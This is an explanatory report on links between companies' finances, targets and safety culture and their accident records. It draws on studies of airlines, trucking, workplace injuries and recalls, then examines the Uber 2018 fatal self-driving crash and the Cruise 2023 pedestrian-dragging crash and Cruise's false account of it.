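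Later studies have mostly supported Rose's finding. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, again found that US airlines with lower profits had more accidents, using more years of data from after 1978. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker (2025), in *Flying safe*, cite a 2020 study of accidents from 1990 to 2009 that found the same result. The link is probably real for smaller airlines, but it is modest.

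New airlines had worse safety records than established ones, which matters for an industry as young as robotaxis. Rose cites figures for 19 jet airlines that entered the US market after 1978. From 1979 to 1986, their passengers faced a 1 in 870,000 risk of death per flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. Only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, in one crash each, so the contrast depends on three crashes.

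### Debt, earnings forecasts and injuries at work

Injuries at work are far more common than plane crashes, so researchers can detect smaller effects in injury data. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from individual US workplaces with the accounts of the companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate the following year rose by 5.6 per cent of the average. The rate of injuries serious enough to make someone miss a day's work rose by 6.5 per cent.

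Debt and injuries can rise together without one causing the other. For example, heavy machinery can injure workers, and it also makes borrowing easier because it is good collateral. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore compared each workplace with itself over time. They found that past debt predicted injuries while current and future debt did not, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. A similar link between injuries and cash flow disappeared when they compared workplaces with themselves, so they looked for events that had suddenly made some companies richer or poorer for reasons unrelated to safety.

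The study used three events that changed how much money companies had: a 2004 tax holiday for profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007–08, and large swings in the oil price. For each event, it compared workplaces whose owners gained or lost money with similar workplaces whose owners did not. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow cuts injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent. A hidden factor could still be responsible, but it would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events. This is the best evidence in any of these industries that a shortage of money causes harm, though the people harmed were the companies' employees, not customers or passers-by.

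Lenders can create the same pressure. Loan contracts often include conditions called covenants, such as a minimum level of earnings, and when a company breaks one, its lender gains more say over how it spends money. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) uses a regression discontinuity design to compare companies just past a covenant's limit with companies just inside it, which should be alike in most other ways. Injuries and illnesses increased after violations, and the increase was larger at companies that were short of finance or had less active unions. The design is persuasive for companies near the limit but provides little evidence about companies far from it, including those with no bank loans.

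An earlier study, Filer and Golbe (2003), found by contrast that companies with more debt committed fewer violations of US workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the sample was small, that the analysis did not compare each company with itself over time, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule an inspector would check.

The stock market can also put pressure on profitable companies. Analysts publish forecasts of a company's earnings, and its share price may drop sharply if it misses them by even a cent. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared companies that met or just beat forecasts with all others, and summarised the results in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Injury rates were about 12 per cent higher in the first group. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, that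 means one employee in 24 was injured instead of one in 27. The sample covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces.

Caskey and Ozel also found that, among companies that narrowly met forecasts, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen and where output per employee had risen. They infer that managers were saving on training and supervision while staff worked faster or longer. The main weakness is that they could not observe what managers intended. A company may narrowly meet its forecast by luck, or because a busy year increased both earnings and injuries.

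The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised an employer's insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In all three cases, an injury costs the company more or someone is better placed to object. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, and more discussion of safety when those companies present their earnings. Analysts' forecasts may tempt managers to cut corners, while their scrutiny may make it harder to do so, and the two studies each measure one of these effects.

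### Recalls and executive pay

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or at greater risk of failing, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and severe recalls. They too used sudden industry-wide losses of cash to test whether the link was causal. Companies with more debt falling due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls afterward.

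The effect of debt on product failures seems to depend on the legal setting. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures* compares China and the United States and reports opposite effects. Distressed companies invest too little and have more product failures where creditors can easily enforce their claims, while companies with heavy debts invest more and have fewer failures where creditors cannot. A finding about debt in one country may therefore not hold in another.

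Recall counts depend on companies' decisions to announce defects as well as on the defects themselves, a problem that accident counts mostly avoid. Carrier Management (2022) reported on a study of 25 years of recalls by listed companies, which found that new chief executives in the consumer products industry were more likely to announce a recall than long-serving ones. George Ball, one of the researchers, believes this is because new chief executives can blame their predecessors. A rise in recalls may therefore reflect worse products or more candour. Recall counts probably understate the link between debt and defects, since a company short of money has good reason to put off an expensive recall.

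*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found more product safety problems at companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options. The link was weaker when the chief executive had founded the company or had been in the job for a long time. Stock options let an executive buy shares at a fixed price. Someone with options on a million shares at $100 makes $50 million if the price reaches $150, but gets nothing whether it ends at $90 or $10. She therefore gains from a bold decision that succeeds and loses much less than the shareholders if it fails.

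A company that plans to grow fast may favour both stock options and early product launches, in which case the pay would be a result of its strategy. The study supports the view that pay can weaken caution, but it cannot show how many recalls a different contract would have prevented.

Khadivar and colleagues extended this research from pay to directors and chief executives, using data on airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. Airlines had more accidents if their directors were less qualified or sat on more outside boards, and fewer if the chief executive had served longer. The link with long service may be due to experience, or to boards dismissing chief executives after a crash, although the researchers used the previous year's data to make the second explanation less likely. They lacked figures for the number of flights, so they used revenue instead. Airlines in countries with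 stronger law enforcement also had better safety records, so the quality of regulation may matter as much as the quality of the board.

### Truck companies and their past records

Trucking resembles robotaxis more closely than flying does, because trucks also share ordinary roads with people who never chose to take the risk. Britto, Corsi and Grimm (2010), in *The Relationship between Motor Carrier Financial Performance and Safety Performance*, matched the accounts of 657 US truck companies with federal safety records and found that financially stronger companies had better safety performance. *Effects of Motor Carriers' Growth or Contraction on Safety* points out that most such studies, including the 2010 one, record a company's position at one moment. They reveal much less about what happens as a company grows or shrinks. That would be useful to know about robotaxi operators that are adding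 cities every few weeks.

Larger truck companies comply better with safety rules, plausibly because they have more money to spend on compliance and more to lose. Jason Miller of Michigan State University tested both explanations using data from 2010 to 2016 on 980 companies with at least 100 trucks each. He found evidence that both apply, according to Walton College's *Miller Examines Trucking Safety Compliance*. However, complying with safety rules is not the same as avoiding crashes, and company size was more strongly linked to obeying the limits on driving hours than to safe driving.

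Wages are another way money can affect road safety. *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* reports fewer crashes at companies based in US counties where truck drivers earn well compared with local households. More recent work, described in BGSU's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* (2026), found that the benefit of higher pay appears to shrink when drivers have few other job options and companies are under financial pressure. A paper for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warns that a company's finances and its managers' priorities probably shape how it pays drivers, so good pay may be a sign of a careful company rather than the reason it is safe.

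Trucking has by far the most data on whether past violations predict future crashes. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) ranks US truck companies with its Safety Measurement System (SMS), which its *Intro to SMS* (2013) explains. The agency gathers 24 months of inspections and crashes, sorts each violation into a category such as unsafe driving or vehicle maintenance, turns the totals into a rate, and ranks each company against others as a percentile. At the time, the system covered 525,000 active companies, with 6.3 million inspections, 11.2 million violations and 255,000 crashes. More than half of the companies must have had no crash in two years, so nobody could tell from crash records alone which of them were careful and which were lucky.

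FMCSA tests the system by calculating rankings from old data and then counting crashes over the following 18 months. Companies that the system would have flagged went on to have higher crash rates than the rest. ATRI, the trucking industry's research institute, studied 471,306 companies and got more mixed results. It reasoned that earlier researchers had found no link because they looked for a straight-line relationship, which is a poor fit for rare events. Using methods designed for rare events, it found that companies with worse scores for unsafe driving, tired driving and vehicle maintenance had more crashes. The link was strongest for unsafe driving. Fleet Owner, a trade magazine, reports that a company with the worst score was roughly three times as likely to have a crash as one with the best.

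In two other categories, companies with worse scores had fewer crashes. One was driver fitness, which covers matters such as licences and medical certificates. A missing certificate is easy for an inspector to record but has little to do with how the truck brakes. The usefulness of a company's count of past violations therefore depends on which violations it includes.

A study for a trade group, the Alliance for Safe, Efficient, and Competitive Truck Transportation, concluded that the scores did not predict an individual company's crashes, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported in 2012. This can be reconciled with ATRI's result. If 10 per cent of the best-scoring companies and 30 per cent of the worst-scoring had a crash in a given period, the worst scorers would be three times as likely to crash, but 70 per cent of them still wouldn't. The scores can therefore help a regulator decide which thousand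 companies to inspect, even if they are a poor guide to any one of them.

The National Academies reviewed the system, which uses about 900 kinds of violation, mostly from roadside inspections, in *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement*. They judged the basic approach sound but criticised the data, especially on how far each company drives, and the way FMCSA had chosen its weights. They recommended a statistical model that treats every violation as evidence of one underlying quality, which they called the company's safety culture, and estimates from the data how much weight each kind of violation should get. FMCSA tried the model and decided not to adopt it.

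### Asking employees about safety

Researchers can also measure culture directly with questionnaires, asking employees, for example, whether their managers would stop a job that had become dangerous. Psychologists call the shared answers "safety climate", meaning the culture as employees see it at one time.

Many small studies have compared such answers with accident records, and meta-analyses combine their results. Christian and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, pooled 90 studies and found fewer accidents and injuries where the climate was better. The link was stronger for a work group's shared view than for one person's opinion. But correlations in this field are typically about 0.2 to 0.3, so climate accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in injuries.

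Accidents also affect survey answers. Employees who have just seen a colleague hurt are likely to rate the company worse, so low ratings collected after an accident will appear to explain it. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus and colleagues (2010) separated studies by whether the injuries or the survey came first. Injuries predicted later safety climate better than climate predicted later injuries, and the link from climate to injuries weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods. Among the topics in the questionnaires, managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

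Underreporting makes the measurement even harder. Employees who fear blame may hide minor injuries and give flattering survey answers, so a company with a bad culture can appear to have a good climate and few accidents. A survey of robotaxi engineers would have the same problem, particularly if they owned shares in the company and expected it to go public.

### How far the results apply to robotaxi operators

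Profit margins are almost useless for comparing robotaxi companies. Rose's equation is based on airlines that mostly had margins within about 10 percentage points of zero, so its predictions aren't credible for companies with much larger losses. For an operator that spends $5 for every $1 it takes in fares, it predicts about 48 times as many accidents as for one that breaks even. Managers of a young technology company expect it to lose money, and they feel pressure when its funding is about to run out, regardless of the size of that year's loss.

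The results for large airlines and large truck companies suggest that businesses with easy access to money protect their safety spending better, so a rich parent company should help a self-driving service. But the service can use that money only if the parent budgets it. Safety staff repeatedly told Cohn and Wardlaw that budget limits set higher up were a serious obstacle, and the researchers note that a workplace may cut safety spending to meet a short-term cost target even when its owner is a large company. A parent can also stop funding the service altogether, as General Motors did with Cruise.

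Findings about targets probably apply to robotaxi operators better than findings about financial hardship do. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at companies that were meeting their forecasts, and Madsen found more accidents at airlines close to their goals, so neither effect requires a company to be short of money. A robotaxi operator has its own targets, such as a launch date or a promised number of cars, and managers close to meeting them may be similarly tempted to put them ahead of safety. Nobody has tested whether operational targets like these have that effect.

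Regulation could make the link between finances and safety weaker or stronger for robotaxis than in the older industries. Airlines must follow detailed federal rules on maintenance and training, which limit how much a struggling airline can cut. Robotaxi operators have fewer such rules and more discretion, so on Rose's reasoning their finances should affect safety more. But they also need state permits, which they could lose after a bad crash, much as the companies in Caskey and Ozel's sample could lose government contracts.

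Most of the measured effects are small compared with the differences between driving systems. Financial pressure raised injuries or accidents by roughly 5 to 12 per cent in the better studies, far less than the 68 per cent gap in police-reportable crashes between Waymo's cars and human drivers. A well-funded operator with poor software would probably be more dangerous than a struggling one with good software. However, these averages may understate the risk of rare disasters, such as a faulty update to a whole fleet.

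Past records need the most care when applied to robotaxis. A truck company's violations predict its crashes partly because it keeps many of the same drivers and trucks from one year to the next. A robotaxi operator can replace its driving software overnight, which may fix an old fault or introduce a new one, so last year's crash rate could quickly go out of date. The way the operator reports crashes and fixes faults is likely to change more slowly, because the same people remain in charge.

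## The official investigation of Uber's fatal 2018 test crash

Accident investigators can sometimes trace how one manager's decision leads to a crash, which averages across hundreds of companies cannot show. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) does this for the death of Elaine Herzberg, 49, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. An Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018.

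Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system. At the time of the crash, the car carried no passengers, and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was on her second lap of an 11-mile test route. The NTSB had the car's sensor logs, video from inside and outside the car, and Uber's staff records. Uber and Volvo supplied much of this evidence and were formal parties to the investigation, so the NTSB's account depends partly on two companies with an interest in its conclusions.

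### The last six seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, just under the limit. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
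| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; too late to steer around it |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Warning sound; plan to slow down gradually |

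Two features of the software explain most of the delay. The system predicted an object's movement partly from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object while she crossed the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones.

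The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, which gave it time to rule out a false alarm and the safety driver time to take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this would avoid the crash altogether. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

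Braking immediately would have made the impact less severe, but Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that immediate braking would have cut the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph under this limit, and to the low 20s under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash.

Uber's design relied on Vasquez to respond to the emergency, but her phone was streaming a television talent show. Video shows that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its logs show no activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and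 start to react in time to prevent the crash.

### Volvo's emergency braking

Volvo built the car with a system that brakes automatically for other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system took control. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

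Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before impact and prevented the crash in 17 of the 20 simulations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results may be too favourable. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and Volvo was assessing its own product. The system was also designed to protect pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going. But a physical test supports the simulation. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, moved a dummy with a bicycle across the path of a car of the same model travelling at the same speed. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably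 before hitting it.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. The technical conflict was real, but Uber could have solved it earlier. Within nine months of the crash, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's braking command would take priority.

### From two people per car to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, who now recorded events on a tablet.

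Uber told the NTSB that switching from two people per car to one was an operational decision that allowed it to run more test cars, and that the tablet made recording simple enough for one person. Uber had earlier said that the change affected only data-gathering and not safety, according to FreightWaves' *Should Uber get out of Waymo’s way and let the grown-ups develop*. The NTSB disagreed, reasoning that a second person could spot hazards the driver had missed and also served as a reminder of the driver's duties. After the change, the driver also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

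In Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), two drivers whom Uber had fired for taking photos with their phones said they would never have done so with a colleague in the car. One of them, Flavio Beltran, had designed the office poster against phone use. Both had a reason to shift the blame, but it is plausible that people break rules less often in front of a witness.

Wired reports that some employees heard Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. Uber says cost was not a factor, and the figures support that claim. Drivers earned about $20 to $24 an hour, and the cars covered 84,000 miles a week by late 2017. At an average speed of 25 mph, a second person in every car would have cost about $4 million a year in wages. Sources told Business Insider that the division was spending at least $600 million a year.

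Mileage targets better explain why Uber put only one person in each car. Hiring and training drivers takes time, and this let Uber drive up to twice as far with the staff it had. Employees told Wired that leaders wanted them to "crush miles", and Jonathan Barentine, who trained the drivers, called the goals "purposely outrageous". He said a company would typically use a lone driver only with more mature software. Cruise still used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

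### Supervision and safety management

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. It gave that duty to the head of operations, who was also responsible for keeping the cars running and had no experience of safety management.

Uber often failed to enforce its own rules. Its policy required drug tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, but Vasquez never took one, even after Herzberg's death. The police found no sign that she was impaired, so this lapse did not cause the crash. The company banned phone use while driving, but put the ban in a general policy booklet that drivers did not have to sign.

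A camera in each car recorded the driver, but Uber told investigators that supervisors checked the video infrequently, usually after a report of a possible violation. Uber still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and it fired nine and retrained nine. More than 18 drivers probably broke the policy, but nobody can calculate how common phone use was because Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. One supervisor told Wired that managers did not want drivers to think that managers were spying on them.

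People are poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails. Researchers call this automation complacency, and it tends to get worse as the machine improves. Google encountered it in 2013, when employees testing its cars on their commutes typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Google ended the trial within weeks, Wired reports. The industry had evidence of the danger four years before Uber removed the second person from its test cars.

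### Accounts from insiders

The NTSB says little about why managers ran the programme as they did. Most of the evidence about their motives comes from journalists with inside sources, and it deserves less weight than sensor logs and company records.

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller sent an 890-word email to the division's head, Eric Meyhofer, and other executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news site, later published it. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the drivers' poor behaviour or the technology. According to Smart Cities Dive, he also said that the cars hit something every 15,000 miles, that drivers had to take over every one to three miles, and that Uber had not promptly investigated several incidents, including one in which a car drove on a pavement. Miller wanted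 a second person back in each car and a much smaller fleet. He also wanted everyone on the project to have authority to ground the cars, according to Packt Hub.

*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that The Information verified the claims with current and former employees. Miller left Uber the same month and by 2019 was chief safety officer at a company developing driver-assistance systems for trucks, according to *Uber Whistleblower* (The Truth About Cars, 2019). That job gave him an interest in criticising rival approaches, but he wrote the email before the crash, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. The email is good evidence that executives received a specific warning, though they had only five days to act on it.

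Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with the official ones. He wrote that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018), which would mean about 14 cases that month. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months, including 33 in which another vehicle hit the test car. The official count covers only cars in autonomous mode, while Miller may have included damage that occurred when people were driving.

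Other reports describe pressure to impress Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that local leaders wanted to give him a glitch-free ride that April, which company documents called "Milestone 1: Confidence". Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn’t Be In the Driverless Car Business* (2018) quotes the relevant passages, which also say that the division was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona and felt pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year.

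Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. Its sources said the division's leaders feared that Khosrowshahi would cancel the project. In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres.

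The engineers gave safety as their reason, writing that sudden manoeuvres were risky if the safety driver did not take over in time and other road users were not paying attention. Uber similarly told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid extreme manoeuvres caused by false alarms. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The timing makes a connection with the demonstration plausible, but the article does not establish one.

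Business Insider's sources said that some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had been eligible and that it had ended the scheme. In its safety report, the company acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". This acknowledgment is the firmest evidence that Uber's targets encouraged risk, because it comes from Uber. For example, a driver may hesitate to take over if managers reward miles driven without human help.

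### How far culture explains the crash

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It named three contributing failures at Uber, all "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture": inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

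There is strong evidence that Uber's decisions contributed to the crash. An attentive driver would probably have avoided it, and so would Volvo's braking system. In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 290 feet and stopped the car in time. Uber controlled the brakes and the software, and could have done much more to keep its drivers attentive.

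The link from those decisions to culture is less certain. The NTSB did not measure culture separately. It inferred a poor culture largely from missing procedures and weak enforcement, then used that culture to explain them. Managers who understood the risks but were short of trained drivers might have made some of the same choices. The NTSB also did not compare Uber's internal practices with those of developers that had avoided a fatal crash. If others had similar gaps, Uber may partly have been unlucky. One death is too few to establish a fatal crash rate, although at 84,000 miles a week Uber would have needed roughly 20 years to cover the distance in which US drivers average one death.

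According to Visual Expert, a website on human perception, the NTSB contradicted its own analysis by blaming Vasquez after explaining how badly people supervise self-driving cars. But her phone began streaming the show at 9:16 pm, a few minutes before the car reached the public road, which looks more like a choice than a gradual loss of attention. Complacency could explain why it seemed safe to her, since she had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. If she had watched shows on earlier trips, a random check of the footage of her could have revealed it.

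### Penalties, reforms and the sale

Ten days after the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for a sum that the daughter told Wired was in the low millions. It later settled with her parents and son. Uber itself avoided criminal charges, which a prosecutor in Arizona ruled out about a year after Herzberg's death.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The plea agreement allowed the conviction to become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to KTNV.

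The settlements were small for a division valued at $7.25 billion in April 2019, when three investors put $1 billion into it. The interruption to its work probably hurt Uber more. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, the company laid off nearly 300 employees in Tempe, and it moved its target for a driverless taxi from the end of 2018 to 2022. This fits the theory that a company has more to lose from exposure than from compensating victims.

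Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber's software now kept an object's past positions when the object's classification changed, accounted for jaywalkers, and braked hard even when braking could only soften an impact.

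The division also set up a safety department, separate from the teams that developed and tested the cars, and hired experienced safety managers to run it. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop, much as Miller had proposed. The NTSB judged that the changes had begun to address the failings. Several of the changes reversed earlier decisions, which suggests that Uber could have avoided those decisions.

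Pennsylvania's transport department told investigators that the crash had significantly shaped the state's July 2018 testing guidance. Under that guidance, a company that wants a permit to test above 25 mph must put a second person in the front of the car or give a lone driver enhanced training. Arizona had not changed its testing requirements by November 2019, so another company could still have tested there the way Uber had.

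It is harder to tell whether Uber's culture changed. Employees told Business Insider in late 2018 that it had not, and that most of the same leaders remained. That September, those leaders had received internal documents that included the line "We need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019." Uber expected its safety management system to take until 2024 to complete, but in December 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving division to Aurora.

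## The inquiry into Cruise and its false crash report

Company culture can also affect what regulators and the public learn after a crash. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her. Cruise told reporters that the car had stopped immediately, and left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA. A year later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false report.

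The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the fullest account. Cruise (2024) published the report and filed it with the CPUC, the state agency that licenses paid rides. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including chat messages staff wrote as events unfolded. An appendix by the engineering consultancy Exponent analyses the crash itself. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the report and the appendix into a single timeline.

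### Growth targets and warnings from staff

GM bought control of Cruise in 2016, when Cruise was three years old and had about 40 engineers. Over the next eight years, GM spent more than $10 billion on it, and its workforce grew to nearly 4,000. The best source on the pressures before the crash is *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to…* (Mathews, 2024), which draws on interviews with 11 former employees and contract workers. Most are anonymous, and at least one had been through Cruise's layoffs, so they may have judged their old managers harshly.

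Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, left at the end of 2021. He and GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had argued over when Cruise should list its shares. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder, took over, and by the end of 2022 Cruise had 70 robotaxis in San Francisco. Former staff told Mathews that Vogt concentrated on scale in 2023. One described an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of that year. Cruise's public target was $1 billion by 2025. The same person said Vogt was deciding where to deploy cars "on the fly at night". Vogt declined to comment.

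These were Cruise's own targets, and there is less evidence that GM pushed for them. Two people told Mathews there was an "undertone" at Cruise that GM was watching and expected results. One of them added that staff knew Waymo's cars were better. GM executives held four of the seven seats on Cruise's board, but GM left daily operations to Cruise's managers.

Some employees thought Cruise was moving too fast. "These vehicles were not ready. And we would say as much," one told Mathews, describing cars that froze in the middle of junctions and could not detect objects close to the ground. Another thought Cruise had launched slightly too early. A third disagreed, saying Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before it began charging fares in 2022 and had cut back or halted the fleet over small problems. These accounts may describe different periods. The third person was talking about the launch,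 when there were few cars, and the disputes grew as Cruise added more.

Regulators also had a warning in August 2023, when a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on, a week after the CPUC allowed Cruise to expand its paid service. California's DMV then limited how many cars Cruise could run. Cruise kept expanding within that limit and planned to open in Los Angeles and other cities, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024). It had also arranged to meet the DMV's director on 3 October to discuss a larger San Francisco fleet, but that meeting became the DMV's briefing on the pedestrian crash.

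There is good evidence that Cruise was in a hurry, but none of it connects a revenue target to the software faults that injured the woman.

### How the car came to drag a pedestrian

At 9:29 pm, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had just set off side by side on a green light at a junction when a woman began to cross on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. During the 2.6 seconds she took to walk through the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would have left the lane before it arrived. Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. Its driver hit her at nearly 22 mph without braking, and later fled.

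The Cruise car was tracking both the Nissan and the woman. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software did not account for possible collisions between other road users, so the car continued at about 18 mph. The Nissan threw the woman into the Cruise car's lane. She landed 21.5 feet ahead of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her.

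Exponent calculated that a braking command at that instant would have avoided contact. The software issued one about half a second later, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her at 18.6 mph. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then moved off again about a twentieth of a second later and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

No human driver could have stopped in 0.78 seconds. Exponent estimates that a person needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to an expected hazard, and then more than a second to brake. The software would have had to respond with no delay. Koopman accepts that some delay may be unavoidable, but argues that a careful driver would have acted sooner. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A slower car would have had more time to stop and would have hit her less hard. Cruise therefore bears some blame for the impact,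 though less than the Nissan's driver.

The dragging resulted almost entirely from Cruise's design. Just before impact, the car's laser sensors could clearly detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over to the edge of the road after a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this.

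One of the car's side cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time, but the software did not identify them. Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet to find a place to stop. It stopped after 20 feet because her body was interfering with a wheel, which the software treated as a mechanical fault.

Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman thinks the car should have waited for remote assistance staff, who connected to it within about five seconds, while it was still dragging the pedestrian. He suggests that Cruise may have made its cars pull over immediately because the city had heavily criticised it for blocking traffic. If so, public pressure made the car more dangerous, but this is a guess because Exponent's published analysis includes no reason for the design and many of its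 technical details are redacted.

### What staff knew and what they disclosed

Some Cruise contractors knew that night that the car had moved after hitting the woman. According to notes from a later interview, one remote assistance operator in Arizona said "you could see and hear the bumps". Another contractor, at the scene, saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photos and videos. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that this information reached any Cruise employee before midnight. Cruise first classed the crash as minor and took about two hours to raise its severity rating. A bystander called emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever did.

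Cruise's managers were preoccupied with the press. Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise had video showing they were wrong. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Vogt chose a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman, and insisted on approving anything that went to the media. Staff eventually showed reporters a longer clip, which ended at about the moment the Cruise car reached her. They also told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", which was false, although the people who drafted that line did not yet know it.

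At 3:45 am, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car had driven on after stopping. When a colleague asked whether the woman had been underneath, he replied, "I believe so". More than 100 people attended a 6 am crisis meeting where the dragging was discussed. The full 45-second video, from nine cameras, reached the channel at 6:28. It had been available for four hours, but Cruise's system had not notified anyone.

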